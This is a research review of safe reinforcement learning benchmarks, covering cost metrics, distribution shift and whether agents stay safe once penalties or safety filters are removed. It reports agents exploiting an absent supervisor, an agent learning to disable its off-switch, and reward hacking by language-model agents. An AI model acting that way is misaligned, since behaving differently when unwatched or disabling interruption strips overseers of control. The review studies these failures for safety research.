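Ray and colleagues justify using a cost limit by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept this for soft constraints such as machine wear or battery charge, but reject it for collisions with people, because no number of catastrophic failures is acceptable. The disagreement depends on what a hazard circle represents. Spending 25 steps in one may well be harmless if it represents rough ground that wears out the wheels, but if it represents a person,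 the limit permits collisions that nobody would accept.

Wagner and colleagues also tested whether algorithms use the cost allowance. They trained four existing algorithms, once with a cost limit of 0 and once with a limit of 15, and measured the safety probability, the share of episodes with no cost. When the limit rose, CPO's safety probability fell from 0.99 to 0.54 on the Circle task with the Car robot. It fell from 0.99 to 0.001 on a task that limits a simulated swimmer's speed, so almost every episode included some speeding. The other three algorithms' safety probabilities also fell on both tasks. The effect was less uniform on the harder Goal task with the Point robot, where CPO fell from 0.86 to 0.69 but TRPO-Lagrangian rose slightly, from 0.79 to 0.82.

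Wagner and colleagues say that the extra allowance brought no substantial improvement in reward on the easier tasks, but their figures for Car Circle are more mixed. When returns from unsafe episodes are counted as zero, TRPO-Lagrangian's average return fell from 11 to 6.8, while CPO's rose from 0.96 to 8.3. Tolerating some cost seems to have made the task learnable for CPO. The experiment compares agents trained separately under different limits, so it shows how strongly the limit affects what an agent learns, but not how a single agent reacts when its limit changes.

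### Averages and their tails

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *SteinGate* (2026) both point out that a limit on average cost can still allow some episodes with very high cost.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measure this with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes. They call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR is within the limit. If a robot has a cost of 250 in one episode out of every ten and zero in the rest, its CVaR is 250, ten times its average, while the steady robot's CVaR is 25, the same as its average. They test five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, looking for policies whose average cost is within the limit but whose CVaR exceeds it. They then study whether training can control the CVaR without losing return.

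CVaR fixes the problem of rare disasters, but the steady robot, which drives through hazards in every episode, still passes this stricter test. The limit itself has to change to rule that out.

### A limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues require a policy that never incurs a cost. At each update, their algorithm, SB-TRPO, estimates the largest cost reduction that a small change to the policy could achieve. It then requires only a fixed share of that reduction, 75 per cent in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to improve return.

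They compared it with ten existing algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five random seeds and a limit of 0 for every existing algorithm. Alongside return and cost, they report safety probability and "safe reward", the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. These are some of the results for Point on Goal at level 2:

| Algorithm | Return | Episodic cost | Safety probability | Safe reward |
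|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 0.86 | −1.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 0.47 | 1.3 |
| FOCOPS (another constrained algorithm) | 6.5 | 88 | 0.34 | 2.2 |

An average cost within the limit can conceal episodes that go well over it. SB-TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO would all meet the usual limit of 25. But SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 came entirely from the 32 per cent of episodes in which its agents broke the constraint, which works out at roughly 56 per unsafe episode, more than twice the limit. The same calculation gives about 81 for TRPO-Lagrangian. These figures are rough because the published averages combine several seeds.

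Safety probability doesn't reflect how much of an episode a robot spends violating the constraint. A robot that touches one hazard for a single step in every episode scores 0, the same as a robot that never leaves the hazards. Safe reward can also mislead, because an episode with a violation counts as zero reward but carries no further penalty. A robot that earns 10 in half its episodes and breaks the constraint in the other half has a safe reward of 5, which is higher than that of a robot that earns 4 in every episode without a violation. In the table, FOCOPS has the highest safe reward although its agents broke the constraint in two-thirds of episodes. Wagner and colleagues guard against this by highlighting a safe reward only where the safety probability is at least 0.5.

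A cost limit of zero also causes a problem for Lagrangian training. Costs are never negative, so the average cost can't fall below the limit and the multiplier can never decrease. Wagner and colleagues report that the result depends heavily on the multiplier's initial value, with low values allowing unsafe behaviour and high values sometimes leaving the agent too cautious to do the task.

Some researchers report better results with other methods. In *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the SSAC algorithm learned policies for the Point robot in Safety Gym with no violations after training converged, while constrained algorithms with a zero limit still had a few. SSAC's cost rate also converged towards zero, as it must in any run if violations stop and training continues long enough. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) found that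 existing constrained methods failed to eliminate violations even with a zero limit, and traced the failure partly to the cost function. They used an automated search to find an additional cost for training. With it, their agents reached zero violations in every Safety Gym environment they tested, with returns comparable to the baselines.

Wagner and colleagues got near-perfect safety only on the easier tasks. They did not test SSAC or AutoCost, so their results don't contradict those reported for those methods. They advise pairing even SB-TRPO with safeguards at deployment.

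Zero cost is much better evidence of a learned prohibition than a cost of 24, but it isn't conclusive, because an agent can also avoid cost by failing to learn the task. On Car Circle, CPO and SB-TRPO both had a safety probability of 0.99, but CPO's return was only 0.96, while SB-TRPO's was 7.5. Videos show CPO's agents moving back and forth near the middle of the circle, never having properly learned that circling earns reward. They rarely crossed the boundary because they rarely went near it. SB-TRPO's agents circled while staying inside the boundary.

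### Separate scores for training and testing

The cost rate covers all of training, so it can overstate or understate how unsafe the finished policy is. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, report both a total cost rate, which is the share of unsafe steps in all of training, and an episodic cost rate, which is the share in test episodes. Like Wagner and colleagues, they aim for a final policy with no cost.

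On a task where a four-legged robot must keep below a speed limit, a Lagrangian agent was unsafe on 8.01 per cent of training steps but 27.17 per cent of test steps. A likely reason is that the robot can't exceed the limit until it has learned to run, so the early part of training is safe by default. An agent trained with no constraint showed the same pattern, with 62.56 per cent in training and 95.34 per cent in tests. On a task that required balancing a pole without letting it swing too fast, the Lagrangian agent was safer in tests, where it was unsafe on only 0.03 per cent of steps, compared with 9.05 per cent in training. The two Lagrangian agents therefore had similar training records, even though one finished policy was unsafe far more often than the other.

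Zhang and colleagues also used a Safety Gym task in which the Point robot drives to a goal among hazards. The Lagrangian agent was unsafe on 2.47 per cent of test steps, which is just within the 2.5 per cent that the usual limit allows but fails the zero-cost standard. Their own method was unsafe on 1.49 per cent of steps but earned about half the return. It also corrects the policy's proposed actions during tests, so its score reflects the policy and the correction together.

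*Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a short project description, likewise proposes separate measures for training and testing, and criticizes published results for ignoring the uncertainty that comes from few training runs. A test score based on few episodes is uncertain too. Wagner and colleagues calculate their scores from the last 50 episodes of each run. A policy that breaks its constraint in 6 per cent of episodes still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 50 in a row without a violation.

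### Beyond the training conditions

All of these measures can be calculated without changing the environment. The cost rate, the violation rate and EMCC describe training, so they cannot show how a frozen policy behaves in a new environment. Safety probability, CVaR and the episodic cost rate describe a policy's behaviour, so a researcher could calculate them for a frozen policy on a floor more crowded than any it had trained on, but Wagner et al. and Zhang et al. calculated theirs on the training tasks.

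CVaR comes closest to indicating how a policy would perform under other conditions, because some of its worst episodes may come from layouts that it handles badly. If the robot's cost of 250 in one episode out of ten always came from a hazard right beside the goal, making such layouts four times as common would raise its average cost from 25 to 100. A high CVaR on the original layouts would warn of that risk, which the average alone would hide.

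The reported cost numbers can reveal unsafe behavior only in layouts that training includes. A robot that stays near the walls because its training hazards were always near the middle of the floor could have an average cost of 0, a CVaR of 0 and a safety probability of 1. More test episodes in that environment would not reveal that its safety depends on where the hazards are.

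## Do other benchmark suites test a trained agent under changed conditions?

AI Safety Gridworlds, which DeepMind released in 2017, includes a task that moves a hazard after training, so it could detect a robot that avoids hazards only by staying near the walls. Another task removes the punishment for breaking a rule. HASARD and CRAX, two much newer suites, have richer environments and stronger algorithms, but their main experiments kept training the agents whenever conditions changed.

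Researchers can add hazards or change the cost function in almost any simulator, so an audit has to distinguish the tests a suite allows from the tests its developers ran. In *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (2022), for example, Gronauer notes that the suite could be used to study safe exploration during training, but treats this as out of scope and compares five algorithms on a constrained cost criterion.

### A punishment that comes and goes

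*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of tasks on grids of at most ten by ten cells. The agent moves one cell at a time and normally loses 1 point per step. In several tasks it earns 50 points for reaching a goal. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

Every task has a reward function, which the agent learns from, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers want. In Safety Gym, by contrast, the training code receives the cost and can use it to correct the policy. A hidden score can still count violations after the agent is no longer punished for them, which helps test whether the agent has internalized a constraint.

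In the absent-supervisor task, the short route to the goal crosses a yellow tile. The agent loses 30 points of reward for stepping on the tile only if a supervisor is present, but the performance function deducts 30 points either way. The designers want the agent to take the long route in both cases. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task, reports a return of 47 and a hidden score of 17 for crossing the tile unsupervised.

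Leike and colleagues trained two general-purpose algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps with 20 random seeds, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent.

Training rewarded this behavior, although it looks like a failure to internalize a rule. The supervisor is present in a random half of the training episodes, and the agent can observe whether it is there. The agent therefore trains in both situations and learns that the tile carries no penalty when the supervisor is absent. The task tests conditional compliance, meaning whether an agent follows a rule even where it has learned that breaking it has no penalty.

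A test of persistence would penalize the agent for stepping on the tile in every training episode, then freeze the policy and remove the supervisor. The two tests could easily give opposite results. An agent that has never experienced an unsupervised episode might keep taking the long route out of habit, while an agent trained by the same algorithm with some unsupervised episodes would take the shortcut.

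Leike and colleagues expected their agents to fail because neither algorithm has a way to work out the hidden function. They acknowledge that the task can seem unfair to an agent built to maximize the reward it receives, but argue that designers often specify rewards badly, so an agent should follow the intent of a reward function rather than its literal terms. A pass would be more informative about internalization than a failure, because an agent that took the long route unsupervised would be giving up reward it knew how to get.

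*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language-model agents on the same task. Over five seeds, the agents averaged an observed reward of 25.80 and a hidden reward of 12.30. If the experiment kept the original payoffs and no agent crossed the tile twice in an episode, the 13.5-point gap means the agents crossed it unpunished in about 45% of episodes.

The gap cannot show whether the agents behaved differently when supervised, because it averages 15 points both for an agent that takes the shortcut only when unsupervised and for one that always takes it. Always taking the shortcut would earn an average observed reward of 32, which is more than these agents got, so they weren't exploiting the supervisor's absence very well. Measuring how often they took the shortcut in supervised and unsupervised episodes separately would show whether they behaved differently.

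In the off-switch task from AI Safety Gridworlds, a tile on the way to the goal has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent can disable this mechanism by taking a longer route to press a button. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions. In the task's backstory, the interruptions keep a robot from colliding with warehouse workers, but the grid contains no workers. The task can therefore test whether an agent interferes with outside control, but not whether it would act safely once that control was gone.

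### A lava lake with a moved bridge

The distributional-shift task does test trained agents on changed hazards. The agent must cross a lava lake by a bridge, and the test version moves the bridge up or down by one cell. After training, Rainbow averaged a return of −72.5 on the test version and A2C −78.5. Both averages are very poor, because any episode that reaches the goal returns at least −50, even if it takes all 100 steps. Leike and colleagues saw agents run straight at the lava or bump into the same wall for a whole episode.

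The average return mixes those two kinds of failure, since an agent that bumps into a wall for 100 steps scores −100 without touching the lava. To show how often the agents did something unsafe, the results would need a separate count of lava contacts.

Leike and colleagues also deliberately trained the agents on only one layout, because an agent trained on many lava worlds would find the test version familiar. But an agent can succeed on a single layout by memorizing a route, a problem that Safety Gym addresses by randomizing its layouts. The result is good evidence that these agents hadn't learned a general way of avoiding lava. It is much weaker evidence about an agent trained under a cost limit on thousands of layouts, because neither A2C nor Rainbow was designed to handle constraints.

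Leike and colleagues describe two kinds of policy that would pass a test in which the lava shifts by one cell. One senses the lava and steers around it. The other follows the path that stays farthest from the lava in the training layout, so it tolerates small changes but would fail if the lava moved far enough. Passing the test therefore wouldn't prove that an agent recognizes and avoids lava wherever it appears.

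*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a wider range of changes on a grid with obstacles and a target. In one, stationary obstacles begin to move one cell per step. In another, the penalty for hitting an obstacle and the reward for reaching the target both fall from 10 to 1, while the penalty for each move rises from 0.0001 to 0.1. This reduces the penalty for hitting an obstacle from the equivalent of 100,000 moves to the equivalent of ten.

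An agent that kept learning would then have much less reason to make long detours around obstacles. This is close to a test of changed costs, but the obstacle penalty is part of the reward rather than a separate cost signal. The change also increases the penalty for movement, so the agent might take a different route even if it treats obstacles the same way.

### Disturbed physics and removable safety layers

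*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides three simulated systems: a cart that balances a pole, a drone that moves only up and down, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Users can set limits on a system's state, such as the cart's position, and on the commands it receives. They can also vary the system's starting state, masses and lengths, add noise or sudden jolts to commands and measurements, or apply outside forces such as wind.

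These disturbances test robustness, which is different from keeping to a constraint without enforcement. Suppose a policy has learned to keep a cart within 1 metre of the centre, and an experimenter doubles the mass of the cart's pole. If the cart now overshoots to 1.2 metres, the policy may still be steering it back towards the centre as before, but too weakly for the heavier load. That would be a failure of skill, and it wouldn't show whether the policy would have kept to the boundary if the penalty for crossing it had been removed. If training already varied the pole's mass over a range that included the doubled mass, the heavier pole isn't a distribution shift.

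*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) builds on Safety Gym with more types of robot, seven types of task and eight types of constraint. Two of its eight algorithms add a separate layer to correct the policy's actions. One of these, Safety Layer, is a form of action projection that predicts costs with a learned linear model.

For example, suppose the current cost is 0.2, the limit is 0.7, and the model predicts that an action of size *a* adds *a* to the cost. If the policy proposes 0.9, the predicted cost is 1.1, so the layer substitutes 0.5, the closest action that meets the limit. The other algorithm, Unrolling Safety Layer, adjusts the proposed action in the direction that lowers a learned estimate of future cost.

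Safety Layer sits on top of an ordinary policy network, so a researcher could remove the layer after training to measure how much the agent depends on it. GUARD's tasks and constraints are customizable, so a researcher could also test a policy on hazards it didn't encounter in training. Zhao and colleagues describe their own GUARD experiments as a comparison of safe algorithms in various task settings.

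### Harder levels with more training

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built *HASARD*, a suite of six tasks on the Doom video game engine in which the agent sees first-person images. They trained six algorithms for 500 million steps with five seeds each, and averaged reward and cost over the last ten data points.

Each task has three levels, some of which would make good tests of distribution shift. In Volcanic Venture, the agent jumps between platforms to collect items and incurs a cost for standing on lava. The platforms are fixed at level 1, change layout periodically at level 2, and also sway at level 3. Lava is the hazard at every level, so a policy trained at level 1 has had the chance to learn about it before a test at level 3.

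Armament Burden, in which the agent collects weapons without exceeding its carrying capacity, is less suitable because level 3 adds acid pits. An agent trained on level 1 wouldn't be breaking a rule it had learned if it walked into its first acid pit.

Tomilin and colleagues moved agents between levels to train them, not to test them. One agent trained for 100 million steps on each of three levels in turn, while another trained for all 300 million on level 3. Both used PPOPID, a variant of the Lagrangian method with a more responsive multiplier. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and avoids poisonous ones. In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at distant targets and tries not to harm neutral units.

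| Task | Training | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy Rush | Level 3 only | 6.65 | 3.89 |
| Remedy Rush | Levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn | 18.82 | 4.90 |
| Collateral Damage | Level 3 only | 11.46 | 5.29 |
| Collateral Damage | Levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn | 15.32 | 5.22 |

Gradual training produced much better agents, but their final costs are weak evidence of what they had carried over from the easier levels, because they trained on level 3 for 100 million steps with the cost penalty on. A test of internalization would measure their cost in the first episodes at level 3, before their weights were updated again. HASARD's main results don't include that figure, and Tomilin and colleagues list transfer learning as future work.

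They also ran PPO-Lagrangian at level 1 with a higher and a lower cost budget. The agents kept to each budget, and stricter budgets led to lower rewards. Like Wagner and colleagues' comparison of two cost limits, this experiment shows how a budget shapes learning.

### How CRAX scores its agents

Tristan Tomilin also led the work on CRAX, a suite released in June 2026 that runs its simulations on graphics processors. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured the suite's peak speed at 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. Their full set of experiments took two weeks on one processor, and they estimate that equivalent experiments would take close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. Extra tests of trained agents would therefore take little computing time on CRAX.

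CRAX has eight tasks, each with three levels.

| Task | What incurs a cost | Change from level 1 to level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Touching solid hazards or entering hazard zones | Eight solid hazards join the 12 hazard zones |
| Push | Touching solid hazards or entering hazard zones | The target for the block starts to move |
| Circle | Leaving the arena or nearing a hazard | The boundary tightens and two hazards appear |
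| Velocity | Exceeding a speed limit | The limit halves |
| Height | Rising above a low ceiling | The ceiling drops from 1.30 to 1.00 metres |
| Pathway | Stepping in a hazard zone | The maximum gap between hazards shrinks from 6 to 2 metres |
| Lift | Letting restricted feet touch the floor | Four feet are restricted instead of two |
| Reach | Moving any part of a robotic arm over a hazard | The number of hazards rises from four to ten |

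Pathway and Reach keep the same rule but make hazards denser, so they would suit a test of a frozen policy if its inputs show where the hazards are. Velocity, Height and Lift change the rule itself. A policy trained at level 1 can't be expected to stay within the stricter limit at level 3 unless its observations indicate that limit. Push mainly makes the task harder.

Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe algorithms with ten seeds each, plus PPO as an unconstrained baseline:

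- PPO-Lagrangian and PPOPID adjust a multiplier during training.
- PPOCost subtracts the cost from the reward at a fixed weight.
- PPO-Sauté adds the remaining safety budget to the policy's inputs.
- P3O raises its penalty while the agent exceeds the limit.
- FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy.
- CRPO switches between improving reward and reducing cost.

Each agent trained for 500 million steps. The limit is an expected cost of 25 per episode on every task, but episodes last 200 steps in Reach and 2,000 in Push, so the limit allows an average cost of 0.125 per step in Reach and 0.0125 in Push. Tomilin and colleagues use a limit on expected cost because it is the most common setting in practice, and they cite SafeOR-Gym, a 2025 suite of operations-research problems, as another example.

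PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level, more than any other algorithm, but earned the highest safe reward on only two of them. P3O stayed within the limit on 71 per cent of the combinations and earned the highest safe reward on eight.

Some passing scores mean very little. On level 1 of Pathway and Height, PPO finished within the limit, with costs of 15.0 and 20.2, although it had ignored costs throughout training. Those tasks can't distinguish an agent that learned a constraint from one trained without one. On level 3 of Lift, five of the safe algorithms had costs below 2, but none of them earned a reward above 0.1. PPO earned a reward of 15.6 there, with a cost of 135.9.

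Other agents used almost all of their allowed cost, as the constrained problem encourages. On level 1 of Goal, PPO-Lagrangian and PPOPID both finished with a cost of 24.9, and CRPO finished with 24.8.

According to one of CRAX's appendices, the reported rewards and costs come from episodes collected during training.

CRAX also measures cumulative violation, which counts only the cost above the limit. If C(t) is the episodic cost at time t in training and d is the limit, the measure is the average over training of:

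max(C(t) − d, 0) / d

Of the three imaginary robots with the same cost rate, the steady one never exceeds the limit, so its cumulative violation is zero. The improving one exceeds the limit by 180 for the first tenth of training. That averages 18 over the whole run, and dividing by 25 gives a cumulative violation of 0.72.

On level 1 of Velocity, PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and P3O all exceeded the limit during training but ended within it. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the limit itself. Cumulative violation, like the cost rate, describes training rather than the finished policy.

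Tomilin and colleagues' study of random seeds is useful for planning such a test. They trained every algorithm with 20 seeds on all eight level 1 tasks, then calculated how wide the 95 per cent confidence interval would have been with fewer. On average, the interval was about ±90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five. Three seeds sometimes gave a misleadingly narrow interval because the runs happened to agree.

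Suppose an experimenter removes a filter and the average cost rises from 20 to 30. With the three-seed margin of 40 per cent, the intervals would be 12 to 28 and 18 to 42, so the rise could be due to chance. Testing the same trained policies with and without the filter would reduce this problem, because the experimenter could compare each policy with itself.

### What changes in CRAX, and when

Tomilin and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. It adapted to the new limits on all the tasks. Tightening the limit lowered reward much more than loosening it by the same amount raised it.

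The paper doesn't report whether a new agent was trained for each limit, but the design of PPO-Lagrangian implies that one was. The limit affects only the multiplier, so a frozen policy would behave identically under all three limits. The experiment is therefore much like HASARD's experiment with different budgets.

PPO-Sauté would allow a different test because its policy observes how much of the safety budget remains. With a smaller limit, a frozen PPO-Sauté agent would observe its budget running out faster and could act more cautiously. The published experiment varied the limit only for PPO-Lagrangian.

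The transfer experiment in CRAX changes enforcement partway through training, but in the opposite direction from a persistence test. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO at level 3 without the constraint for half the available steps. They then used its weights to initialize a safe algorithm, which trained with the constraint for the other half.

Starting from an unconstrained policy improved performance in Pathway but not in Goal. In Reach, every algorithm except FOCOPS exceeded the limit after the transfer, and Tomilin and colleagues suggest that unconstrained policies are hard to adapt to the safety requirements in that task.

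Unsafe habits therefore outlasted the addition of a penalty in Reach, at least for the length of the experiment, but this doesn't show that safe habits would outlast its removal. Adding a penalty requires an agent to give up shortcuts that earned it reward, while removing one lets it gain reward by rediscovering them. A persistence test would start with the constrained agent, remove the penalty while learning continued, and track how quickly the agent's costs rose.

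In the table below, "Software" marks something that a researcher could do with the suite, whatever experiments its developers ran.

| Suite | Enforcement removed | Costs changed after training | Hazards unlike those in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds | Partly tested: the punishment is absent in half the episodes, but visibly so and during training | No result | Tested: the bridge over the lava moves by one cell |
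| safe-control-gym | Software: includes safety-certified controllers | Software: users can define new constraints | Software: disturbs commands, measurements and physical properties |
| GUARD | Software: two algorithms have separate safety layers | Software: users can define new constraints | Software: users can build new tasks and hazards |
| HASARD | No result in the main experiments | Different budgets during training | Agents kept training on each new level |
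| CRAX | The reverse: a constraint added to an unconstrained policy | Limits of 15, 25 and 35, apparently with a new agent for each | Agents kept training on each new level |
| Safety Gym | No separate test after training | No result; recommended as a transfer experiment | No result; software can create the layouts |
| Safety-Gymnasium with SafePO | Evaluation on the training task only | No result | No result; software can create the layouts |
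| OmniSafe | Evaluation on the training task only, with a cost cut-off still active for some algorithms | No result | No result; researchers would have to supply the environment |

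## Does an agent stay safe when its safety filter is removed?

Agents often do not stay safe without their filter, but the result depends heavily on how they were trained. Yang and colleagues trained a simulated robot with a filter as the only safety measure. It reached its goal in 98.8 per cent of tests with the filter on and 38.7 per cent with it off. When training also penalized the robot for proposing unsafe actions, switching the filter off lowered success only from 99.0 to 92.7 per cent.

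The benchmark suites' main results include no comparison of agents with and without a safety filter. The evidence comes from researchers who study filters, shields and masks and tested their agents both ways.

### How an agent comes to depend on its filter

Suppose a robot's policy proposes driving into a hazard, and the filter substitutes a detour. If the training code records the detour's reward as the reward for the proposed action, the robot learns that driving into the hazard earns that reward.

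Write Q(s, a) for the expected return when the robot actually carries out action a in state s and the filter stays on afterwards. Write φ(s, a) for the action that the filter lets through. The value that the robot learns for a proposal is then:

Q_φ(s, a) = Q(s, φ(s, a))

If the filter turns "drive on" into "detour", both proposals have the same value, so the robot has no reason to prefer the safe one. Its proposal near the hazard then depends on chance and on its habits from elsewhere on the floor, where driving on is usually right.

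How the training code handles the intervention makes a difference. Imagine that the policy proposes driving on with probability 0.6 and the detour with probability 0.4, and that the detour turns out one unit better than expected. A simple learning rule raises the score of the credited action by 0.1 × (surprise) × (1 − its probability), and lowers the other action's score by the same amount. After one intervention:

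- With no penalty, driving on gets the credit, and its probability rises from 0.60 to 0.62.
- With a penalty of 3 for the intervention, driving on gets a net −2, and its probability falls to 0.56.
- With the corrected action, the detour gets the credit, and the probability of driving on falls to 0.57.

Without a penalty, the robot also gets the same credit when it proposes the detour itself. The two kinds of update cancel out on average over many encounters, which matches the indifference in the equation.

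Training on the corrected action gives the robot an example of what to do, but it can also teach the robot to avoid the correction. If the filter brakes hard and the robot loses time, the return is lower than expected, so the update makes braking less likely and driving on more likely. Corrected actions also violate PPO's assumption that the actions it learns from came from its own policy.

A filter also limits which states the robot encounters in training. A robot that has never been inside a hazard, or moved too fast to stop, has had no practice recovering. Once the filter is removed, a single bad action can put the robot in a situation it has never faced.

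### Docking a spacecraft with the filter on and off

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents in 88 configurations, with ten random seeds for each. They then ran every agent's final policy 100 times with run time assurance and 100 times without it.

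In their main task, a small spacecraft has to dock with another one. It starts at rest 100 to 150 metres away and has to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. Its speed limit falls as it approaches, from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. The filter enforces this limit and a much higher cap on speed in any direction. The task has a two-dimensional and a three-dimensional version.

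Hamilton and colleagues compared five kinds of training. Two used no filter, and one of those penalized violations of the speed limit. The other three used a filter. One of these added no penalty, one penalized the agent each time the filter intervened, and one put the filter's corrected action in the training data. The table gives results for PPO with one type of filter, which simulates a backup controller and hands control to it when the agent's proposed action would leave no safe way out. "Speeding steps" is the average number of steps per episode in which the agent broke a speed limit with the filter off.

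| Training | 2D success, on | 2D success, off | 2D speeding steps | 3D success, on | 3D success, off | 3D speeding steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 0.73 | 0.27 | 144 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 149 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Filter, no penalty | 0.92 | 0.34 | 148 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 152 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.2 |
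| Filter, corrected action | 0.02 | 0.00 | 90 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 15 |

In 2D docking, agents trained with a filter but no penalty for its interventions succeeded in 92 per cent of episodes with the filter on and 34 per cent with it off. Without the filter, they broke the speed limit on 84 per cent of steps. Agents trained with the penalty still did worse without the filter in 2D, but in 3D they did as well without it as with it, and hardly ever broke the speed limit.

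Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes learn to depend on the filter and that any training with one carries this risk. They attribute this partly to luck, because some of the ten agents in an affected group became dependent and others did not. Unlike the agents in the absent-supervisor task, these agents had no input showing whether they were supervised, so they couldn't have learned a separate behaviour for each case.

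#### What the drop in success measures

Hamilton and colleagues consider an agent dependent on its filter if its return and success drop significantly when the filter is turned off, and they say that only an agent trained with a filter can develop this dependence. But the first row of the table shows a similar drop, from 0.73 to 0.27, in agents that never trained with a filter. Those agents had learned to fly too fast, and the filter slowed them down enough to dock.

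A drop when the filter is removed shows that the agent needs the filter, but not that training with the filter created the need. A better check is to compare agents trained in different ways, all with the filter off. In 2D docking, agents trained with the filter but no penalty had a success rate of 0.34, slightly better than the 0.27 for agents trained with no safety measure. Agents trained with a penalty for actual violations reached 0.93. The first two groups lost reward for arriving too fast to dock, but they were never penalized in training for breaking the speed limit on the way in.

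A small drop in success can also hide unsafe behaviour. With another type of filter, which uses a precomputed safe region, the 2D agents trained without a penalty succeeded in 85 per cent of episodes with the filter and 83 per cent without it. By this measure, they didn't depend on the filter. But with it off, they broke the speed limit on 155 of about 230 steps, because they had learned to approach fast and slow down at the end.

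#### How much the penalty has to hurt

The size of the penalty may explain why it worked in 3D and not in 2D. Each intervention reduced the agent's reward by 0.001, while each step over the speed limit reduced it by at least 0.1 and a successful docking added 1. In 2D, agents trained with the intervention penalty still needed the filter about 108 times per episode, for a total penalty of roughly a tenth of the docking reward. Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

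In 3D, agents trained without a penalty for filter interventions had an average return of −33 even with the filter on. Only the speeding penalty is large enough to produce such a score, so the filter must have let some speeding through. If the agents trained with the intervention penalty were also penalized for speeding during training, as the list of rewards suggests, they learned partly from real violations. Their good result would then be weaker evidence that penalizing interventions is enough on its own.

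#### The pendulum, and a second algorithm

Hamilton and colleagues' third task is to keep a pendulum within one radian (about 57 degrees) of upright. PPO agents trained with a filter and no penalty had a return of 988 out of 1,000 whether the filter was on or off, and the filter never intervened in their test episodes. This is a weak test of whether agents depend on the filter, because the reward is highest when the pendulum is upright and still, so agents can learn to satisfy the constraint from the reward alone. Agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty did just as well.

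Even on the pendulum task, PPO agents trained on corrected actions did much worse without the filter. Their return fell from 851 with the filter, which intervened about 28 times per episode, to 307 without it. Unfiltered, they let the pendulum swing out of bounds after an average of 65 of the 200 steps. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that so many interventions near the boundary kept the agents from exploring alternatives. SAC agents trained on corrected actions had a return of 985 with or without the filter.

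In docking, however, the SAC agents almost never succeeded under any form of training, so their success rates had little room to fall. Their returns did fall in 2D docking with the filter from the table. SAC agents trained without a penalty went from a return of 0.5 with the filter to −49 without it, and broke the speed limit on 357 steps per episode. Hamilton and colleagues report that dependence on the filter was more common with PPO, but that comparison is hard to judge because the SAC agents had not learned docking.

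Hamilton and colleagues advise penalizing violations and training without a filter where that is acceptable. Where training must be safe, they recommend a filter with a penalty for interventions, preferably one that intervenes only at the last moment. Filters that make small, frequent corrections got agents to dock sooner in training, but generally lowered their return. Hamilton and colleagues also cite a 2021 method by Wagener, Boots and Cheng, which uses "advantage-based intervention", as achieving optimal performance without safety checks at deployment.

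### Snakes that trained without a shield

An experiment with the computer game Snake shows that a larger penalty doesn't always solve the problem. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) used a two-player version in which each snake tries to eat all the apples of its colour first or to cut the other snake off. At every crossing, a shield estimates how likely each available corridor is to lead to a collision soon, and blocks the ones that are too risky.

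They trained a snake in four ways. One had no shield and learned about collisions by losing games. One had a strict shield, which blocked any corridor with more than a 1 per cent risk. The other two had what Könighofer and colleagues call an informed shield, which also gives the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked action. One of these was strict, and the other blocked only risks above 50 per cent. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one. These are the results for a snake whose rewards encouraged it to take risks:

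| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Permissive shield with penalties | 741 | 925 | 184 |

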